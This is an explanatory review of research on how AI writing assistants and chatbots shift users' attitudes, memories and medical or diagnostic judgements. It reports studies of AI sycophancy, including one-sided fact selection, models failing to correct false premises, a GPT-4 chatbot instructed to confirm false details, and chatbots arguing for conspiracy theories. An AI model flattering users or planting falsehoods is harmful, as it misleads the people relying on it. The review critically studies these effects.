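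*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

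Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from writing with the assistant, not just from its arguments. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to match. Attention could also explain some of the difference, since people can skim a list but are already looking at the end of their own sentence when a suggestion appears there.

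About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. This group was self-selected, which would normally be a reason for caution. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them. If that was true here, the people who accepted nothing probably started out further from the assistant's position, which makes their shift harder to dismiss.

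The facts in these suggestions were not always right. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a writer who typed "In my view" and saw a suggestion that America should make the death penalty illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the death penalty does not always violate the amendment. A reader could take the suggestion as an opinion about what the amendment should mean or as a mistaken statement of the law. The suggestion's influence comes partly from its wording and partly from what it asserts.

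### Did it help to warn people?

In the second experiment, 1,097 people stated their attitudes weeks in advance and then wrote about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of people who wrote with an assistant moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without one did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

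Explaining the assistant's bias afterwards did not move participants back, which also suggests that they weren't merely saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. If they had been, learning of the bias should have changed their answers. But the result doesn't have to mean that they were helpless. Someone who has read a good argument against fracking can reasonably still find it good after learning that a biased program supplied it. The bias should make them wonder which arguments they did not see, but a warning can't supply those.

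Warnings have worked better in a different setting. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans held a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about economic policy. Each person held a view that conflicted with the consensus among academic economists, and ChatGPT tried to change it while remaining truthful. Some had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and this warning made ChatGPT less persuasive.

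These participants could see that ChatGPT was arguing with them, and the warning linked it to their political opponents, whereas Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants were busy writing their own essays. Either difference could explain the contrast. In the ChatGPT experiment, the warning probably helped people hold on to a misconception. A warning that lowers trust in everything a chatbot writes will make people less receptive to its corrections as well as its slant.

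### When the chatbot adopts the user's framing

The user's question can also introduce the framing. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives the example "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" A good answer would correct the mistake about France before giving a number. The experiment tested a small language model, Minerva-7B, on the same falsehoods phrased in five ways. When the question took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, the model failed to correct it 18 times. With the other four phrasings, which included stating the falsehood openly and then asking for the truth, it failed between one and four times. The model evidently had the correct information but often failed to use it unless the question called for it.

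That result came from one small model. *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models* (Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the leading models of late 2025 with 320 prompts containing misinformation on ten subjects. The prompts varied in whether the user seemed open-minded, what the user wanted the answer for, whether the user claimed to be an expert and how complex the prompt was. The researchers rated how strongly each of 2,560 replies corrected the misinformation. The models corrected it less often and less effectively when the user claimed expertise, wanted the text for creative work or wrote in a closed-minded way.

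The odds of a strong correction were 74% lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which implies a smaller percentage difference in the number of strong corrections. For example, if Claude had strongly corrected 80 out of 100 falsehoods (odds of four to one), Gemini would have strongly corrected about 51 (odds of about one to one).

Some of these differences seem appropriate. A novelist who wants dialogue for a character who believes the earth is flat doesn't need to be told that it isn't. The effect of claimed expertise is more worrying, because anyone can claim it. A person who is sure of a falsehood, and whose question reflects that certainty, also most needs the correction.

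Testing accuracy with one version of each question can miss this problem. *FramingQA* (2026) compared differently slanted versions of questions about law, medicine, finance and simulated robots, and found that models that scored well on each version could still change their answers between versions. For example, a model could get 10% of questions wrong in one wording and a different 10% wrong in another. It would be 90% accurate both times, but its answers to 20% of the questions would change with the wording.

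All three findings are about models, and none of the studies behind them measured what people believed after reading the reply. A user is misled in this way only if they ask a slanted question, the model doesn't correct the slant, and they accept the answer. Most people in Fisher and colleagues' study began with a neutral question, but the topics were unfamiliar to them, and people who already have a view probably ask more leading questions.

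### What agreement does to people

A sycophantic chatbot goes along with the user's opinions as well as their assumptions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied this in conflicts between people, where there is often no fact to check. Participants got advice from a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, and in one experiment they discussed a real conflict of their own. Those with the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

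One possible explanation is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. An account of a quarrel can leave out one side and still be accurate in every sentence, so this is a case of selection as well as flattery. The omission may also be an error, but in a real quarrel the chatbot has only the user's account, and some users are in the right. The live experiment is therefore better evidence that sycophancy influences people than that it leads them to the wrong decision.

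In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, comparing chatbots that agreed with the user's political opinions with chatbots that disagreed. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The researchers also separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, and found that one-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation affected how much they enjoyed the conversation. If this is right, training a chatbot to flatter less would not help much unless it also stopped selecting facts to suit the user.

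Users often don't notice when a chatbot's answers are slanted. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. The Transmitter reports that people often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study also called a slanted writing assistant balanced, and did so more often when its slant matched their own opinion.

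### Doesn't every summary frame?

Anyone who summarises a text has to leave things out and choose words for the rest. An anonymous reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper therefore objected that a slight change of tone or emphasis "might actually represent reasonable editorial judgment rather than harmful bias". The reviewer also pointed out that the researchers had not compared the models with human summarisers. Alessa and colleagues conceded that they could not say which were better, but replied that AI produces summaries on a scale that people could never match, so what matters is whether its biases are acceptable.

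This reply is not enough, because whether a bias is acceptable depends partly on what people would otherwise have read. For product reviews, that is the original review, and the customer's own verdict is a clear standard, which news interviews lack. Alessa and colleagues argued that all parts of an interview are equally valid, but the editor who weighed the peer reviews answered that summarising would then be pointless. The objection is therefore strongest against the interviews, where the models changed the tone most often.

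*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found less political bias in AI summaries of political news than in the human-written articles they summarized. But among politically neutral articles, 6% of those from left-leaning outlets got a left-leaning summary, and 9% of those from right-leaning outlets got a right-leaning one. These summaries rarely leaned the opposite way from the outlet (1% or less). Neutral articles on abortion got left-leaning summaries more often than right-leaning ones (10% against 4%). The summaries might therefore give a fairer account to someone who mostly reads partisan articles, but would occasionally give a less fair one to someone who reads neutral articles.

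Shu and colleagues used human-written text from Wikipedia as a comparison, but Wikipedia's editors also choose what to include and how to word it. Readers of GPT-4o's text ended up slightly to the left of Wikipedia's readers, but the study does not show which account was fairer. A direct test would give people and models the same sources and word limit, then compare the judgements of readers who did not know who had written each summary.

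Even if chatbots frame no more than people do, their framing could matter more because so many people use the same few models. Different writers' slants partly cancel out, but a slant in one popular model pushes all its users the same way. Newspapers and television networks have also long repeated one slant to millions of people. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. That may be true of a very close election, but none of these experiments measured votes. Most measured attitudes within minutes, so they don't show whether the shifts last.

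Sycophancy would affect a population differently. A chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes supporters and opponents of a policy further apart, but the average opinion may hardly move. A study that compared only the averages could find no influence, even if most of the participants had become more extreme.

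## What happens when patients and doctors consult a chatbot?

Medicine offers a firmer test of how chatbots affect judgement than political opinions or film trivia do. Doctors can agree in advance on what is wrong with an imaginary patient and how soon that patient needs help, so researchers can mark people's answers. Researchers can also compare people who know the subject with people who don't.

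### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants had to choose a level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

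The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

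| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models did far worse than the models alone. In each chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of the final responses named a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming one. If a third of the chatbot users' responses did so, about 47% of the control group's would have.

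The chatbot groups chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, which was not clearly different from the control group's rate. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI "has the medical knowledge" but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation fits the results for identifying conditions better than those for choosing care. Without users involved, the models chose the right level of care only 56% of the time on average, so even a user who communicated perfectly would often have got bad advice about what care to seek, which is the more important question.

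### Where the information went missing

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the user had any useful suggestion to consider, and by at least another 34 points between the chatbot's suggestions and the user's final response.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed for a diagnosis, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which can lead the chatbot to consider only one explanation.

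The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss is harder to explain. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. Jones and colleagues' students had the same difficulty with questions they felt unsure about.

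By this measure, the participants relied on the chatbot too little. A response counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions didn't lower the score. Someone who copied everything the chatbot suggested would therefore have scored about 69%, twice what the participants scored. But this way of scoring favors long lists, and a patient who leaves with five possible illnesses doesn't necessarily know what to do next.

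Having another language model play the patient is a cheaper way to test a medical chatbot. When Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right care 57% of the time. They used the chatbots more effectively than people did, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated how useful the chatbots were. Their scores on individual scenarios also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard to diagnose.

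Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that asked good questions might recover much of the information missing from patients' initial accounts.

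Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still do not judge urgency reliably. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Given 60 scenarios in 16 variations each, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the scenario included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms. A worried person who repeats such reassurance to a chatbot may therefore receive the same reassurance as medical advice.

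In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases. No patients took part in either test, so it is unclear how much better people would do with these newer models.

### How people rate medical answers

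Bean and colleagues' participants had to extract advice from a conversation. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked the simpler question of how people judge a finished answer. They had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

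In one of three experiments, 96 people without medical expertise read a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers were rated slightly higher than the doctors' answers, but that difference could be due to chance, as could all the differences in willingness to follow the advice.

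The evidence that people "over trust" these answers, as the title says, is weaker than it looks. An answer went into the low-accuracy group if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been mostly right. The physicians also knew that AI had written them. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, so it is hard to fault the public for rating the two alike.

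The doctors had also written hurriedly, with misspellings and stray abbreviations, and participants found their answers harder to understand. This may partly explain the ratings. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, style had a similar effect, with a conversational tone making false health claims more believable. The participants were also imagining someone else's problem. Still, the study shows that people without medical training gave fairly high marks to answers that physicians had doubts about, which is a concern when nobody else will check the answers.

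### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Radiologists worked with AI before chatbots became common. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists sorted breast X-rays into the categories of a standard scale. Beside each image they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI classifier, a program that sorts images but does not converse. The classifier was simulated, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

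| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the images without suggestions, so these gaps combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The very experienced group included only five radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

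*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a similar test with a chatbot. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or conventional medical sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

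Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18 points.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in reasoning and 37 in diagnosis on the cases where they appeared. The course did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

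The trial also had no comparison group working without a chatbot. The same team had included one in an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. There, 58 physicians with AI training scored 71.4% if they could use a language model and 42.6% if they had only conventional resources. In the later trial, physicians who received planted errors in half their cases averaged slightly more than 71.4%. The two trials had different participants and perhaps cases of different difficulty, so this doesn't prove that a chatbot with so many errors is better than none. But the result makes it hard to treat the later trial as a reason for doctors to avoid chatbots.

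### Doctors who receive a model's ordinary advice

Planting errors in an AI's answers shows how wrong answers affect people, but planted errors are usually far more frequent than a good model's own. Several studies in 2026 used the AI's answers unaltered.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Doctors in one group worked alone. Those in the other gave their own diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it.

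Before seeing the suggestions, doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4% of the time. They may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew they would get help. The 20-point difference between the two groups is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the 32-point improvement within the AI group.

Only one of the 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often doctors who were right gave way to a chatbot that was wrong. The 69 appear to include every initially correct answer in the AI group, even those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor.

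For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin conditions, before and after showing them an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with help. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was wrong in 48 decisions where the physician had initially been right, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%).

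Everyone in this study answered alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking twice. The 35% is also imprecise because it rests on so few cases. But *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found a similar pattern with an image-reading system. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without help. Only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong, while AI assistance corrected 477 in other readings. However, pathologists could have been right at first in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they abandoned at least three in ten of their right diagnoses (12 of 39) when the system was wrong.

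Doctors who start with the right answer therefore seem to abandon it fairly often when the AI is wrong, but with a good system it is uncommon for the doctor to be right and the AI wrong. Whether the AI helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as with the break-even point for puzzles. Correcting 110 wrong answers while introducing 23 new ones would do more harm than good if the corrected mistakes were trivial and the new ones were missed cancers.

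Consulting a chatbot doesn't always improve doctors' judgement. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases about equally well with and without GPT-4. In another trial, with 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores for decisions about treatment and further care by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which two ways of working with AI both improved diagnosis.

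| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The researchers scored their cases differently, so the rows can't be compared. Within each trial, though, the AI alone scored highest, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people working with AI usually do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. But these are tidy written cases, and an AI that does well on them may do less well with a real patient whose records are incomplete.

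### What expertise protects against

Doctors who already have a diagnosis in mind can compare the AI's answer with it, which seems to help them resist false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI wrongly marked harmless features on brain scans as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI when it exaggerated a finding.

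Expertise may help less when the AI overlooks something, because an expert may not look at what it missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Skitka measured the same kind of omission error in students using a simulated cockpit.

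An AI can also confirm an expert's mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error. Doctors have no obvious reason to recheck an estimate when the AI agrees with it.

Experts also often reject correct advice. The doctors in Bentegeac and colleagues' trial kept a wrong answer in 93 of the 178 cases where GPT-5 had the right one, and Chanda and colleagues' physicians did so in 61 of 171. Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts. Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear difference in how much the AI helped more and less experienced doctors, but their trial was too small to rule out a difference.

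Neither trial tested whether doctors are better than patients at telling a chatbot what it needs to know. GPT-5 and CORA already had the written case, so the doctors only had to judge a suggestion. Bean and colleagues' participants had to decide which symptoms to mention, and many left out something important. Doctors would probably do better at this, since they know which symptoms matter.

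## Do the effects last after the conversation ends?

An AI's wrong suggestion can lead to repeated mistakes if a doctor learns a wrong rule from it instead of just copying it once. A doctor who wrongly learns that a certain kind of shadow on a scan is harmless, for example, will repeat the mistake with later patients, even with the AI switched off. To tell copying from learning, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again. The lasting effect could be a belief, a bias (a tendency to err in one direction) or a false memory.

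### Inherited bias

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran what they believed were the first experiments on whether people keep an AI's bias after they stop seeing its suggestions. Participants sorted pictures of imaginary tissue samples, made up of dark and light cells, into diseased and healthy. In one version of the task, a sample was diseased if it had more dark cells than light ones. Some participants also saw suggestions from a simulated AI, which was a classifier, not a chatbot. It wrongly called every sample with 40% dark cells diseased and was right about all the others.

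The table shows how often people misjudged those samples in the second and third experiments, which had about 200 participants each.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its error when they worked without it, though about half as often in Experiment 2. People who started without the AI made its error as often as anyone else once they had its suggestions, although Vicente and Matute had expected the practice alone to protect them.

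These people may have learned a wrong rule, or they may only have been slow to start looking carefully again. Vicente and Matute favour the first explanation, partly because of how people classified five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In Experiment 3, people who had started with the AI put 74% of these samples in the category its error favoured, compared with 53% for people who had not yet used it. The instructions didn't say how to classify such samples, so people could reasonably use any available clue. They had less reason to keep misjudging the 40% samples, especially as 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's suggestions.

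Vicente and Matute's evidence doesn't support their claim that biased suggestions can influence people "in the long term", because the second phase came straight after the first and consisted of only 25 or 40 samples. There is a little evidence from real work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted unintentionally after they repeatedly saw an AI's predictions.

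### How a small bias can grow

An AI can also learn a bias from people and pass it on to others in a stronger form. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A classifier trained on these answers labelled 65% of new sets "more sad".

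Fifty other people then did the task with this classifier. In each trial they gave an answer, saw the classifier's and could change theirs. They had answered "more sad" 50% of the time before they used the classifier. With it, their initial answers rose from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave each of these answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that trial, so they weren't copying it.

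The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. Suppose 53% of the training answers are "sad" and the pictures contain no useful information. A classifier that answers "sad" 53% of the time will match about 50% of the training answers (0.53² + 0.47²), while one that always answers "sad" will match 53%. Training rewards matches, so it favours always answering "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on random answers with this slight lean, it always answered "sad". When they trained one on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias was only 3 points.

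The growth from the first group of people to the second has two parts. The classifier's bias was 15.3 points above 50%, about five times the first group's 3.1 points. By the last block, the second group had absorbed about three-quarters of it, or 11.4 points. So the bias grew by a factor of

5 × 0.75 ≈ 3.7.

If someone trained a new classifier on the second group's answers, the bias could grow again, up to a limit of 50 points. Glickman and Sharot call this a snowball effect, but they ran the loop only once in this experiment. The bias grows only while the factor by which the classifier exaggerates it, multiplied by the share people absorb, is above 1. A classifier trained on nearly correct answers doesn't exaggerate, so people who absorb three-quarters of its bias would end up less biased than the people whose answers it was trained on.

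Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's did not become more biased. This was partly because those answers leaned less towards "sad" (55%), but who participants thought had given the answers also mattered. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with another person, and in 32% when the researchers presented the other person's answers as an AI's.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a follow-up where people used only that algorithm. People took on a much smaller share of the algorithm's bias than they did with the faces. An algorithm that was always accurate reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so AI can also teach people to be more accurate. Participants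 thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had about the same influence.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed white men. People were asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces, and after seeing some of these pictures they chose a white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns barely changed.

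None of these systems was a chatbot. They also repeated the same error many times, which makes it easy to learn, whereas a chatbot's factual mistakes vary from question to question. So the results probably apply best to a consistent slant in a chatbot's answers. Glickman and Sharot measured the bias during the task or soon afterwards, so their results don't show whether it lasts.

### False memories

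In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used a chatbot and tested people again a week later. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. One group answered no questions before the memory test. The other three answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail, such as a mention of the robbers' car when the robbers had come on foot. One of these groups filled in a form, another used a "police chatbot" with a fixed script, and the third used a GPT-4 version that commented on each answer. The researchers had told GPT-4 to confirm the false details.

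The table shows the average share of the five false details that people reported remembering.

| | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Users of the GPT-4 chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 false details out of five, or 36.4%. Chan and colleagues write in places that this is the percentage of users who were misled, but the share who accepted at least one false detail could be much higher.

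The false memories lasted a week, but the gap between the GPT-4 group and the group with no questions shrank from about 26 points to 16 because the second group's false memories nearly doubled. The first memory test may have caused this increase, since its questions also mentioned the false details. People also took the same test twice, so some may have remembered their earlier answers better than the robbery. After a week, the GPT-4 group was still more confident in its false memories than the group with no questions.

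Some of these may not have been memories. One participant told the chatbot, "I'm not sure there was a robber with a tattoo." It replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo. Someone who thinks the police have records might give that answer without picturing any tattoo. A false belief about what the police know could have the same consequences in a real investigation as a false memory, but it might be easier to correct. The experiment also had no human interviewer who confirmed the false details, so it can't show that a chatbot is worse than a person who does the same.

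The follow-up study *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that slipped subtle falsehoods into a conversation. The 180 participants had read an article, and misleading conversations gave them more false memories of it and made them less confident about what they remembered correctly. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the experiment tested only immediate recall, so it doesn't show how long the false memories last.

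### Lowering belief in conspiracy theories

The longest follow-up comes from a study in which the chatbot tried to make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against their own version of it. A control group talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory lowered people's ratings of their belief in it by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 out of 100 to 64, and the effect was still there two months later.

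*Science* later published a warning about the paper. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that two independent experiments at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results. The immediate effect therefore seems solid. There is less evidence that it lasts, because only the first of the two studies, with at most 748 people, included follow-ups after ten days and two months.

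The method also works on new theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports two experiments, with 472 and 1,042 people, run in the days after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events compared with an unrelated conversation or a page of facts. One to two months later, the researchers asked about different conspiracy theories and found lower belief in some analyses but not others.

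### Raising belief, and correcting it

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the same method works in the other direction. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

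Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11.0. Some rise remained because a chatbot can pick true facts that suggest a false conclusion. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

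After the misleading conversations in the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the effect. But people who had only heard the case against their theory ended up 12.1 points below their starting point. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief ended up 3.2 points below the starting point after the correction and 12.9 points below it among people who had only heard the case against their theory. The misleading conversation may therefore have had some lasting effect, although the correction was a different kind of conversation and might have been less persuasive anyway.

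This correction worked much better than telling users of a slanted writing assistant about its bias, which did not change their attitudes. The correction probably worked better because it addressed the specific claims people had heard, while telling users about the bias did not. Outside an experiment, someone would have to know which claims were false to correct them, and the people who believed those claims would have to pay attention to the correction.

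Because the correction came immediately, nobody knows how long the raised beliefs would have lasted. To find out, researchers would have to leave people misled for weeks, which is hard to justify ethically. So there is evidence that a chatbot can lower belief in a conspiracy theory for two months, but no comparable test of how long raised belief lasts. The lack of a test is no reason to think that false beliefs fade faster.

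### Months and years of use

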